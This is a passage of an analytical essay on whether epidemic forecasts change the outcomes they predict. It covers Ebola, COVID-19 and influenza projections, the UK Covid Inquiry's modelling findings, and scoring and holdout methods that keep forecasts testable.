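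Part of this pattern comes from the way hubs measure error. The weighted interval score is in units of deaths, cases or admissions, so a 10 per cent miss adds ten times as much to the score when there are 5,000 admissions as when there are 500. Lopez and colleagues adjusted for the number of cases and still found that most teams did worst when cases were rising and second worst when they were falling.

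Governments and the public often change course at turning points, so their responses to the forecasts could have caused some of these errors. A self-defeating forecast of a rising epidemic would be too high as the wave turned. But a model that extends the recent trend makes the same error even if nobody reads its forecasts. Suppose weekly admissions are 100, 200, 400, 600, 600 and 400, and an unpublished model adds the latest weekly change to the latest count. It forecasts 300 for the third week, which is 100 too low. It forecasts 800 and 600 for the last two weeks, each 200 too high.

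Many real forecasts lagged in this way. Lopez and colleagues classified forecasts by whether they predicted a rise, a fall or neither, and found that predictions of a rise were most common for the weeks when cases were peaking.

Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025) tested a simple correction for extrapolation in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*. They multiplied each forecast by a factor that shrinks as the predicted total grows, to mimic how an epidemic runs out of people to infect. They set the strength of the correction by checking which value would have improved earlier forecasts. The correction reduced the error of two years of the US COVID-19 hub's ensemble forecasts by 5.2 per cent overall and 10.0 per cent before and during peaks.

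Some of the error at peaks therefore came from forecasts that didn't expect the wave to level off, but this doesn't explain why the waves did. A correction that shrinks the largest forecasts most would also help if large forecasts made people more careful. Gibson and colleagues fit the correction's strength to past errors, so it would adjust for any such caution as well as for immunity.

Reporting problems can also create or hide a turning point. If hospitals have reported only 80 per cent of the latest week's admissions, a rise from 500 to 600 looks like a fall to 480. The German system corrects for this with nowcasts, which estimate the current number from incomplete reports. However, disruption over the Christmas break made some of its nowcasts too high in early January. In the United States, hospitals had to report influenza admissions from 2 February 2022. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza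 forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* notes that this raised the reported numbers while influenza was already increasing.

Lopez and colleagues tested whether reporting problems explained their results. They removed the weeks whose case counts were later revised, and in a separate test they removed weeks with unusual counts along with the weeks that followed. The results hardly changed, so these problems are unlikely to be the main cause. The tests don't rule out slower changes, such as more people testing themselves at home.

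New variants and holidays cause similar errors. The CDC posted its last case forecasts as Omicron was starting to spread, and the data from earlier variants used to fit the models gave little indication of such rapid growth. In the winter of 2025–26, forecasts missed a rise and fall in influenza around Christmas and New Year, when people travel, schools close and some patients put off seeking care. The CDC's evaluation doesn't include estimates of how much any of these contributed.

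### How much could be a response to the forecasts

The direction of the errors limits how much feedback can explain. Precautions prompted by an alarming forecast make the forecast too high, so they can't explain why forecasts were too low while waves were growing. Feedback could explain those errors only if low forecasts made people careless enough to speed up the spread. In the US forecasts of deaths, models generally lost more points for predicting too few deaths than for predicting too many. The German models that expected the peak in late January forecast it too early, whereas precautions would have made the real peak come earlier than forecast.

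Precautions could still have made some forecasts look more accurate than they were. Suppose a forecast predicts 800 deaths, and 1,200 people would have died if nobody had seen it, but people take precautions and 1,000 die. The precautions have cut the measured error from 400 to 200. A small error at a turning point therefore does not prove that a forecast had no effect.

People's responses to the ensemble's one-week forecasts can also explain little of those forecasts' errors, because the effects mostly take longer than a week to appear in the data. People who die of COVID-19 have typically been infected for about three weeks, so someone who stays at home because of today's forecast can hardly affect next week's deaths. Yet Cramer and colleagues found that the ensemble's median forecasts were inaccurate during the selected waves even one week ahead. The ensemble's one-week case forecasts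 also failed in November 2020, before many prevented infections could have shown up in the data. Responses to earlier forecasts might have contributed to these errors.

A large effect, if there is one, is therefore most likely to be found in forecasts made three or four weeks ahead that were too high, especially forecasts of cases. Cramer and colleagues mention that forecasts may be part of a feedback loop, but they did not design their evaluation to measure one.

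Accuracy scores alone can't distinguish between these causes. In the second week of the worked example, the model forecast 620 admissions and hospitals admitted 530. Its score is 80 whether the wave was ending anyway or the forecast led people to prevent 90 admissions. Scoring more forecasts in the same way wouldn't distinguish between the causes either.

Comparing models with each other has the same problem. If the published forecast of 620 prevented 90 admissions, another model that forecast 530 would score better, even though it would have been 90 too low if nobody had acted. A hub that gives more weight to recently accurate models would then favour the second model. From February 2021 the US hub ran a weighted ensemble like this for cases, alongside its simple median. The weighted version did no better, which Lopez and colleagues attributed to limited past data and changes in which teams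 took part. Feedback would be another reason for caution, because the weights, like a retrained model, depend on outcomes that earlier forecasts may have changed.

In the 2025–26 influenza season, teams submitted forecasts from 22 November, but the CDC did not post any until 12 December. Readers of the CDC's website therefore can't have caused errors in those first three weeks. But those weeks came too early in the season to be a good comparison for the surge in late December. The weeks after the CDC stopped posting COVID-19 case forecasts are also a poor comparison, because Omicron was spreading at the same time.

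## Projections that moved governments, from Ebola to Omicron

The forecast hubs' archives don't record who acted on a forecast or why. Minutes, emails and testimony provide some of this information for a few famous projections, but they don't establish whether people were already changing their behaviour or whether a projection was wrong for some other reason.

### Ebola in Liberia and Sierra Leone

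On 23 September 2014 the CDC estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. News reports such as *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015* (Sheridan, 2014) presented the higher figure as a worst case.

In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues assumed that the trends of late August would continue, with no additional interventions and no change in behaviour. They expected about 8,000 cases by the end of September, doubling roughly every 20 days and somewhat faster in Liberia. Six doublings over the next 16 weeks would bring the total to 512,000. Their larger figure included a correction for underreporting. They compared the number of hospital beds the model predicted would be in use on 28 August with experts' estimates of the number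 actually in use, and the gap suggested 2.5 times as many cases as the official count. That multiplier relied on expert opinion about a single day, and Meltzer and colleagues warned that it could change.

The same model showed how the epidemic could end. It assumed that patients were infectious for six days and that how many people they infected depended on where they received care. Multiplying its daily rates by six gives the averages below.

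| Where the patient is | People each patient infects | Share of patients at first | Share in a control scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment unit | 0.12 | 10% | 25% |
| Home or community, with precautions and safe burial | 0.18 | 8% | 45% |
| Home, without isolation | 1.8 | 82% | 30% |
| Average over all patients | | 1.50 | 0.65 |

An epidemic grows while each patient infects more than one other person on average. On these figures, isolating about half of all patients would stop the growth, and isolating 70 per cent would shrink the epidemic about as fast as it had been growing. If treatment units began to expand on 23 September, reported cases would peak at 1,335 a day. Starting a month later would raise the peak to 4,178, and starting two months later would lead to 10,184 cases a day by 20 January.

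Governments and international organisations did expand the response. In *Ebola in West Africa*, the CDC calls the model key to the speed and scale of the US and global effort, and mentions that the African Union mobilised nearly 1,000 staff. The agency is judging its own projection. According to Infection Control Today, the published figures left out a US relief effort that was already under way. Publication therefore can't have started that effort, although officials may have seen earlier results, and the public figures may have helped to enlarge it.

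The outcome differed sharply between the two countries. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the projections with the cases reported by 27 December. In Liberia the model had projected about 226,000, and the country reported 8,012. In Sierra Leone it had projected about 7,600, and the country reported 9,409. A single response to a single publication doesn't easily explain a 28-fold overestimate in one country and an underestimate next door. (The response may still have helped Sierra Leone, if its epidemic would otherwise have grown even faster.)

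Liberia's weekly cases had also peaked, at about 600, in mid-September, before the CDC published anything. If they had stayed at 600 a week, Liberia would have had about 12,000 cases by late December, so almost all of the gap between the projected 226,000 and the reported 8,012 comes from the end of exponential growth rather than the later decline. Most people who fell ill in mid-September had caught the virus a week or so earlier, so whatever stopped the growth began before the projection came out. The international effort could still have kept growth from resuming. Part of the apparent peak could also reflect cases that an overwhelmed health system failed to report.

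In its *Questions and Answers* (2015), the CDC attributed the change to new treatment units, home care kits, community education and changes in behaviour. Other modellers had allowed for such changes from the start. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* presents a model in which rates of hospitalisation and safe burial vary over time.

None of this refutes the CDC's model as a conditional projection. It was about 9 per cent too high for Liberia over its first 11 days, and about 7 per cent too low for Sierra Leone over 16 days. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become very unlikely as help arrived. They also wrote that it might be better to project no more than three months ahead, although their headline figure was for a date nearly five months away.

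### Report 9 and the British lockdown

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published Report 9. Its most extreme projection was about 500,000 deaths in the UK if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Its projection for "mitigation", the government's plan to slow the epidemic without stopping it, was more relevant to ministers. The team projected that even under that plan, patients needing critical care would far outnumber the beds.

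The model, CovidSim, follows simulated individuals who meet in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. Van Basshuysen and colleagues cite a later analysis that found the model's results especially sensitive to three of its many parameters: how long people carry the virus before becoming infectious, how soon cases isolate, and how far distancing reduces contacts. The last depends on how people behave, and so perhaps on what they have heard about the projections.

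The government asked people to avoid social contact on the day the report came out, and it ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The philosopher Jonathan Birch traced how the advice of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) changed, and van Basshuysen and colleagues follow his account. At first SAGE listed measures without saying which goal to pursue. By 9 March it had endorsed mitigation but left the choice of measures open. On 18 March, two days after first discussing the Imperial paper, it recommended closing schools immediately. Birch suggests that a graph comparing projected demand for critical care with the number of beds may have shown some members the size of the shortfall for the first time.

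That link is plausible, but other evidence weakens the case that Report 9 was decisive. Imperial's influence began before the report. Counsel told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that Ferguson had emailed a paper on the timing of interventions to Ben Warner, an adviser in Downing Street, on 10 March. Ferguson said he wouldn't have done so if he had thought SAGE's communications with the government properly reflected his views. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, testified that models did not play a big part in the move towards lockdown. Warner's written evidence partly supports Cummings, according to Simmons in *The Covid Inquiry is exposing lockdown's dodgy models*.

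Officials could also have reached the same decision with much simpler arithmetic, without simulating the whole epidemic. According to a passage of the Inquiry's report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025), SAGE estimated by the time of the lockdown that cases were doubling every three to four days and that London's intensive care units would be full within ten days. If demand doubles every three and a half days, it rises about sevenfold in ten days, so a unit that is already a fifth full would run out of beds in that time.

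The projection of 500,000 UK deaths assumed that the government would take no measures and that people would not become more cautious on their own. Many people still took the lower death toll in the first wave as proof that the model was wrong. Lucie White, one of van Basshuysen's co-authors, quotes Ferguson's view that the projected outcome was "never really going to happen". Van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that the projection was not self-defeating in the strict sense, because the government's action only determined which of several scenarios came closest to reality.

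The model's assumption about how fast the epidemic was spreading seems to have been reasonable. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson estimated that infections had doubled every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, within the range that Report 9 explored. He was assessing his own team's work, but his estimate is close to the one SAGE made at the time.

The assumption that people would not act on their own was much weaker. Van Basshuysen and colleagues cite studies showing that people in many places reduced their contacts before governments ordered them to. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) cites the statistician Simon Wood's finding that infections in Britain were probably falling before the lockdown began, and the example of Sweden, which never imposed a comparable lockdown. Sweden had fewer deaths per head in the first wave than England, but several times as many as Norway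 or Finland. Its experience is evidence that an epidemic can start to shrink without a mandatory lockdown, but it doesn't show what happens without the projection, because Swedes could read about Report 9 too. After mid-March 2020, it would be hard to find a European country where people had not heard alarming forecasts.

The gap between 500,000 and the actual toll may also have affected later policy. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think scepticism about Imperial's projections may have contributed to the government's refusal in autumn 2020 to order a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, which SAGE was urging on the basis of new modelling, but they do not document this.

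### What the Inquiry found about the modellers

In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Heather Hallett, published its report on political decision-making, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). The report concluded that SAGE provided high-quality advice under intense pressure, but it also includes evidence that the government's expected reaction influenced the modelling before anyone published a projection. John Edmunds, a member of the government's pandemic modelling group, testified that the group had been slow to model lockdowns in detail. He had not been sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable, so the modellers spent less time on them in early March than they should have. Ministers then had less information about the option they eventually chose.

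Hallett blamed this partly on ministers, who never stated their objectives and limits clearly. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, said officials later asked questions too detailed for the available evidence, and requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed the group.

At first, the modellers also had almost no contact with the behavioural scientists who advised SAGE. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, described the early links as "non-existent". In these models, the effect of any restriction depends on how far people reduce their contacts, which the behavioural scientists studied.

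Witnesses disagreed about whether the advice relied on too few teams. Leon Danon, another modeller, told the Inquiry that groups from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated, which made the advice less robust. Ferguson complained that waiting for several groups to produce comparable estimates caused delay. On 11 February, his team published an estimate of the share of infected people who die, but the modelling group's consensus statements did not include one until after 1 March. Both complaints could be right, since adding teams helps catch errors but slows agreement.

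Some of the early errors had little to do with anyone's response to a forecast. Advisers admitted they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. The BBC reported Vallance as saying they had been wrong to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer. Pym reports the Inquiry's finding that containment had failed by 12 March, when experts still did not know how widely the virus had spread (*England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*).

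### The 23,000 deaths

Hallett found that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have begun a week earlier, and rejected the criticism that imposing it was wrong. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), modelling showed that England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020. The Inquiry also found that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

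The modelling came from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Knock and colleagues, which estimated a 48 per cent reduction in deaths. The Inquiry converted this into 23,000 fewer deaths by subtracting the estimated number from the actual number. It said in its executive summary that modelling had "established" the reduction.

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. It said that "established" overstated the certainty of a result that depends on unavoidable assumptions, and that the Inquiry had misunderstood what the figure described. The summary attributed the whole saving to an earlier mandatory lockdown, but Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

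The benefit of locking down a week earlier depends on whether the voluntary measures before it also start earlier. Suppose infections quadruple in a week without any measures, grow by 50 per cent in a week of voluntary measures, and fall during a lockdown. If both sets of measures start a week earlier, the country avoids a week of unrestricted growth, and the rest of the wave is 75 per cent smaller. If the lockdown replaces the week of voluntary measures, the country avoids a week of 50 per cent growth, and the rest of the wave is 33 per cent smaller.

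The distinction also affects what Wood's result would mean for the Inquiry's finding. If infections were already falling by 23 March, the voluntary measures and people's own caution had done much to reduce transmission. Starting them earlier could still have saved many lives, but making the measures mandatory earlier would have added less.

The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too definitive. He noted that the main report is more cautious, and that Knock and colleagues' paper had not made clear how it treated voluntary measures. He maintained that Hallett's finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model. The regulator had not questioned that finding. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further than the regulator, arguing that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according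 to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

Models that move the measures earlier normally assume that people would have complied just as well on the earlier date, an assumption that got too little attention in this exchange. The voluntary measures would have begun on about 9 March, when the UK had recorded only a handful of deaths. By 23 March almost 300 people had died, and people had been reading about Report 9 for a week. If fear of the disease and of the projections made people comply, the same request two weeks before the lockdown might have achieved less. The 48 per cent estimate could then be too high even if the rest of the model is sound, and there is no earlier British lockdown to check it against.

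### The White House and a forecast that was too low

On 26 March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, forecast about 81,000 COVID-19 deaths in the United States over the next four months, with a range of roughly 38,000 to 162,000. The forecast assumed that distancing measures would remain in place until the end of May. IHME's early model fitted a smooth curve to the number of deaths, relying heavily on Wuhan's experience, rather than simulating infection. In that curve, daily deaths fell about as quickly as they had risen.

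Three days later President Trump extended the federal distancing guidelines to the end of April. His advisers publicly cited IHME's work and showed its projections at a White House briefing on 31 March, along with their own range of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths. This makes the link between forecast and policy unusually visible, but Trump was also citing Imperial's projection of 2.2 million American deaths if nobody took precautions, so the record doesn't show that it was IHME's figures that persuaded him.

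In early April IHME lowered its forecast to about 60,000 deaths by August. The country passed that number before the end of April, and by early August it had recorded more than 150,000.

As with the hubs' forecasts that were too low, precautions can't explain this error. The reassuring figures could have encouraged states to reopen early, and many did reopen before the end of May. Reopening early would break IHME's assumption and might account for some of the later deaths. It can't account for the first 60,000, because nearly everyone who died by the end of April had caught the virus before any state began to reopen. The forecast failed mainly because American deaths did not fall as steeply as IHME's curve.

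IHME's forecast also failed while its main assumption still held, so it was a much clearer failure than Report 9's projection of 500,000 deaths. Anyone who compared only the size of the errors would probably think Report 9's projection was the clearer failure.

### England's reopening in July 2021

The government postponed lifting England's remaining legal restrictions from 21 June 2021 to 19 July because of the Delta variant. Modellers expected reopening to produce a large summer wave, based on assumptions about vaccination, the spread of Delta and how quickly people would return to normal social contact. The health secretary warned in early July that reported cases could reach 100,000 a day, and on 18 July Ferguson called that level almost inevitable.

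The government went ahead with reopening anyway. Reported cases in the UK peaked at around 50,000 a day in mid-July and roughly halved over the next two weeks.

Ministers went ahead, so no new restriction can have made this forecast wrong. Individual caution is a more likely explanation. People did not go back to their old level of contact on 19 July, and official warnings may have been one reason. But Ferguson's remark probably had little effect, because cases peaked at almost the same time he made it, and people test positive several days after infection.

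Other things had changed in the preceding days. The European football championship, which had drawn people into pubs and homes to watch together, ended on 11 July. Schools were closing for the summer, the weather was hot, and the contact-tracing app was sending large numbers of people alerts to isolate. Scotland's team left the tournament in June, and Scottish schools closed earlier than England's. Scottish cases began to fall in early July, about two weeks before England's. That timing fits football and school holidays better than a reaction to forecasts about England's reopening. Growing immunity probably also contributed.

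The forecast was wrong mostly about when the epidemic would turn and how large the turn would be. The same weakness appears throughout the forecast hubs' scored records.

### The Omicron scenarios

In December 2021 modellers had to make projections for Omicron, a variant that spread much faster than Delta and whose severity was unknown. On 11 December a team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published scenarios in which about 25,000 to 75,000 people in England would die of Covid-19 by the end of April if the government added no further measures. The scenarios differed in how well Omicron escaped immunity and how well boosters worked, but all of them assumed that it was about as severe as Delta.

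England had already reintroduced mask rules in many places and advice to work from home. On 12 December the prime minister brought forward the deadline for offering all adults a booster to the end of the month. On 20 December the cabinet considered and rejected further restrictions. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland tightened their rules around Christmas.

The wave was very large but killed far fewer people than most of the scenarios projected. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), which reproduces part of the Inquiry's report, says that an estimated 5 million people were infected at the peak and more than 30,000 died in the UK between November 2021 and June 2022. England has about five-sixths of the UK's population, so its proportionate share would be about 25,000 deaths over those eight months. Deaths in England over the scenarios' five months were therefore probably near or below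 the bottom of the projected range.

The assumption about severity was wrong in this case. The Inquiry describes Omicron as less severe than earlier variants, and publishing scenarios did not affect this. Doctors in South Africa had reported milder illness in early December. British scientists were wary of relying on these reports because South Africa's population is younger and had a different history of infection and vaccination. These differences were a fair reason to be cautious, but not to leave out milder scenarios.

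The response may also have lowered the death toll. Many people cancelled gatherings before Christmas, and the Inquiry considered the faster booster programme sensible. But the scenarios already included boosters, so only the extra speed could have been a reaction to the scenarios, and ministers were also reacting to cases that were doubling every two or three days. Government policy is an unlikely explanation for the low death toll, because England did not restrict gatherings further and the countries that did had waves that were not dramatically different.

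Medley was asked in public that month why the published scenarios did not include a milder variant. He replied that the group generally modelled what officials asked for, and that decision-makers were mainly interested in situations that might require a decision. This is a reasonable way to prepare for a bad outcome, but it means that the scenarios did not show the range of likely outcomes, although much of the press presented them that way.

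### Whether influence counts as success

Van Basshuysen and colleagues defend a version of the appraisal view, on which a model's effects count towards its success, because models are meant to guide policy as well as to predict. If accuracy were the only standard, a model would look worse the more it persuaded people to change course, and people would have less reason to trust it next time. Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare the modeller to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking and drinking. If he changes his habits and lives, nobody thinks less of the doctor, even though she can't prove that he would have died.

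They think a model's influence may count when people judge it in hindsight, but must not affect how modellers build, choose or use it. They call letting it do so "wishful modelling", and think that adjusting a model to produce a desired reaction would destroy its value as a source of knowledge. Their position therefore differs from the view that a forecaster may exaggerate to save lives. They also think influence can be harmful. A graph of hospital beds, for example, may have drawn attention away from economic and psychological harm, and so led to worse decisions overall.

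The best objection to this standard is that it protects bad models. The modeller can claim to have given a correct warning if many people die, and an effective one if few do. Ortmann objected that any failed forecaster can use people's reaction as an excuse, and that objection is stronger when forecasters also get credit for the reaction. A model that overstated deaths tenfold and frightened a government into a needless lockdown would have been extremely influential. Calling that influence a success requires knowing that the lockdown saved lives, which means knowing what would have happened without it. That estimate usually comes from another model, sometimes one built by the same people. The 48 per cent figure in the Inquiry's report came from Imperial, which had also urged the government to suppress the epidemic.

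This also weakens the comparison with a doctor. A doctor's warning about smoking relies on studies of thousands of smokers, some of whom quit and some of whom didn't, so researchers can check the prediction in those who kept smoking. An epidemic in one country happens once, and comparisons with other countries are rough, as the arguments over Sweden show.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues can answer that their view still allows a model to be refuted, because it judges models by their influence as well as their accuracy. The cases partly support them. The CDC's Ebola model made short-range predictions that people could check within weeks. Report 9 included scenarios with different combinations of policies, and its assumed growth rate could be compared with later estimates. IHME's forecast could also be checked, and it was wrong. But nobody can check the number that attracts the most attention,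 which is how many people would have died if nobody had acted.

On balance, the critics are right that a model deserves no credit merely for being influential. Evidence that the CDC's projection sped up the Ebola response shows that the projection was important, but it would have been just as important if the response had been a mistake. Van Basshuysen and colleagues are right that a projection has not failed merely because the scenario it assumed never happened. They also report a proposal by Friedman and colleagues to grade a model on the difference between its projections with and without a policy. Ministers need to know that difference, but Friedman and colleagues concede that it is difficult to measure when only one of the two scenarios ever happens.

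## Forecasts and trials that stay testable after people act

Many forecasts can still be tested after people respond to them, though a projection of deaths if nobody acts cannot. Hospitals and health agencies have to plan for the testing in advance.

The simplest way to keep a forecast testable is to forecast something that the response can hardly affect, such as next week's deaths or the number of patients arriving. But a one-week forecast gives an agency too little time to prevent a surge, and an accurate forecast of arrivals doesn't show whether the hospital's staffing calculation is right. If people most want a forecast of the quantity they are about to change, the forecaster can give a separate forecast for each action they might take.

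### A separate forecast for each action

Boudreau, Allen and colleagues (2023) made conditional forecasts for two vaccination campaigns. One vaccinates people at random, and the other proceeds more slowly but targets people with many contacts. For each campaign, their model gives the probability of different numbers of cases over time. An official can then compare the campaigns by the expected number of cases, the number in a bad scenario and the chance of passing a critical level. They could check the method only against simulations, because they had no suitable data on real interventions.

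In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij prove when a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist. Call the forecast F, the action A and the outcome Y. They require that

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

where do(F) means that someone issues the forecast F. In words, once the action is fixed, the outcome has the same probabilities whichever forecast came before it. Their social-distancing example, described earlier, meets this requirement because the forecast affects cases only through the decision on distancing.

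The requirement holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. The first condition fails if people read the forecast and stay at home whatever the government does.

The second condition is less obvious. Suppose ministers get private news of a dangerous variant half the time, and they restrict gatherings if they have this news or if the forecast is high. Under restrictions, there are 900 cases a day if the variant is present and 500 if it isn't. After a high forecast, ministers always restrict gatherings, and cases average 700. After a low forecast, they restrict gatherings only if they have heard about the variant, so cases under restrictions average 900. The correct number for "cases with restrictions" therefore still depends on the forecast.

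The theorem concerns causal diagrams, which show what can affect what. If a diagram meets both conditions, every system that fits it has a correct conditional forecast. If it doesn't, at least one system that fits it has no such forecast, although a particular hospital or epidemic might still have one.

### What goes wrong in practice

Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement may be hard to justify in practice, partly because governments have many possible actions. Ten measures that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, and an agency observes only one combination at a time.

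The action in a conditional forecast is often vague. A forecast of what will happen if masks are compulsory depends on how many people wear them, which officials may not know. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* cites a study in Kenya in which 12 per cent of people said they did not wear masks, while direct observation suggested that nearly 90 per cent were not complying.

The most serious problem is that governments choose actions for reasons that also affect the outcome. Suppose restrictions always cut cases by 30 per cent, from 1,000 to 700 in a bad week and from 200 to 140 in a mild one. If the government restricts gatherings in nine of ten bad weeks and one of ten mild weeks, weeks with restrictions will average 644 cases and weeks without them 280. An official who used those averages to forecast cases with and without restrictions would wrongly conclude that restrictions more than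 double cases.

Analysts can fix this example by comparing bad weeks with other bad weeks. But in a real epidemic, this week's infections are both partly a result of earlier restrictions and a reason for new ones, so holding infections constant removes part of the earlier restrictions' benefit from the estimate. *Time-varying confounding in epidemic intervention evaluations* (2025) warns that only conditioning on the sequence of interventions gives biased estimates for this reason. Methods such as marginal structural models address this problem, but they generally require a record of every important reason for each action.

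### Why ordinary scoring rules fail

Even a correct conditional forecast can get a worse score than a false one. Forecasters usually use a proper scoring rule, under which an honest forecast has the best expected score. The standard proof that a rule is proper assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

Boeken and colleagues give an abstract example that can easily be applied to a hospital. Suppose opening an overflow ward relieves crowding 50 per cent of the time and diverting ambulances relieves it 25 per cent of the time. The hospital chooses whichever option has the higher forecast probability of relieving crowding. It grades forecasts by the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

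An honest forecaster reports a 50 per cent chance that opening a ward will work and a 25 per cent chance that diverting ambulances will. The hospital opens the ward, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.25, where lower is better. A dishonest forecaster reports 20 per cent for the ward and 25 per cent for diversion. The hospital diverts ambulances, which works a quarter of the time, and the expected score is 0.19. The dishonest forecaster looks perfectly calibrated, and nobody can test the 20 per cent because the ward never opens. Even if two software suppliers made these forecasts in good faith, a hospital that kept the better-scoring one would keep the one that was wrong about the ward.

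In this example, the forecast for the chosen action is at least correct. Boeken and colleagues prove that nearly any ordinary scoring rule can reward a false forecast even for the action people take, depending on how they respond to forecasts. This happens when a false forecast leads people to choose an action whose result is easier to predict than that of the action they would choose given accurate forecasts.

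They also prove that two repairs work. In the first, the hospital pays the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out. If it pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, the honest forecaster earns 0.5 on average and the dishonest one 0.25. But a forecaster who reported 90 per cent for the ward would also earn 0.5, because the hospital would still open it. The hospital therefore adds a small payment for accuracy, weighted below the smallest difference in benefit between any two options. If this payment is 0.2 times one minus the Brier score, the honest forecaster earns 0.65 in total on average, the exaggerating one 0.62 and the dishonest one 0.41.

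This repair requires the hospital to put a number on benefit, know the smallest difference between its options, and always choose the option with the best forecast. It also leaves the forecast for the rejected option almost untested. The payment would be the same for any diversion figure below 50 per cent.

The second repair removes the part of the score that no forecaster could avoid. If an event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is

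(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The second term is 0.25 for the ward and 0.19 for diversion, so steering the hospital towards diversion improves the score. Boeken and colleagues show how to use repeated outcomes, at least two for each action, to get an unbiased estimate of the first term alone. Scored on that term, both forecasters in the example get zero, so the dishonest one gains nothing.

The dishonest forecaster doesn't lose anything either, unless the hospital sometimes opens the ward against the forecast. If it does so on a random tenth of occasions, the forecast of 20 per cent has an average error term of 0.09 on those occasions. An older method, which Boeken and colleagues attribute to Chen and colleagues, also relies on such variation. It divides each score by the probability of the action taken, so the score is multiplied by ten when the hospital opens the ward against the forecast. The honest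 forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.44 and the dishonest one's is 0.53. The hospital has to know the probability of each action, which is easy if it chooses by lottery.

### Grading a forecast by the supplies it would send

*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) also scores a forecast by the decision it leads to. In its setup, an official uses a forecast to divide a fixed supply among several places. The best division, according to the forecast, usually gives every place the same chance of having enough. The allocation score is the unmet need from that division that could have been avoided with perfect foresight.

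In one of their examples, a forecast puts average needs at 1 unit in one place and 4 in another. With 10 units available, its shape implies sending 2 to the first and 8 to the second. The places turn out to need 1 and 10, so the second is 2 units short. Even perfect foresight would have left a shortage of 1, because total need was 11. The score is the difference between the two shortages, which is 1. A forecast with average needs of 2 and 8 would lead to the same division and score, because the official divides the supply by relative need alone.

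One study tested forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions during the first US Omicron wave by using them to divide an imaginary supply of 15,000 units among the states two weeks ahead. The US hub's ensemble left an average avoidable shortage of 389 units. Dividing the supply in proportion to population left a shortage of 464, and no individual model did better than this. The model with the best weighted interval score ranked only fourth among the models on allocation.

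This is useful for testing whether a forecast could help with a particular decision, but it doesn't solve the feedback problem. Gerding and colleagues assume that supplies meet need without changing it, so their method suits ventilators and oxygen but not vaccines meant to prevent illness. If a district received vaccine because of a high forecast and then had fewer cases, the score could count this success as a poor allocation.

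### What a holdout group costs and what it estimates

A hospital can directly estimate how patients would fare without its risk score by not using the score for a randomly chosen holdout group. Suppose a score gives 1,000 patients a year a 30 per cent risk of deteriorating. The software alerts nurses to 800 of them and sends no alerts for the other 200, who get the care they would have had without the score. In the alerted group, 160 patients (20 per cent) deteriorate, compared with 60 (30 per cent) in the holdout group.

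The holdout group shows that the score correctly predicted the risk without an alert. It also shows that alerts cut that risk by about 10 percentage points, preventing about 80 cases among the 800 alerted patients. Without the holdout group, the hospital would know only that 20 per cent of alerted patients deteriorated when the score had predicted 30 per cent. That could equally mean that the alerts were useless and the score was too high.

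In the holdout group of 200, about 20 patients deteriorated who would not have done so with an alert. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the benefit of alerts runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points. A holdout group of 50 would reduce the number harmed to about 5, but the interval would widen to between −3 and 23 points, so the hospital couldn't rule out that the alerts did nothing.

The holdout group also makes retraining safer. A model refitted to all 1,000 patients would predict a 22 per cent risk. If the hospital sends alerts only above 25 per cent, these patients would stop getting them and their risk would return to 30 per cent. A model refitted to the holdout group keeps predicting 30 per cent. (If the score affects care only through alerts, patients below the threshold can stay in the training data, but if doctors see every score, the hospital has to hold out patients at all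 levels of risk.)

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large the group should be. For N patients, of whom n are held out, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model fitted to n holdout patients. A larger holdout group leaves more patients without a score but improves the scores for everyone else.

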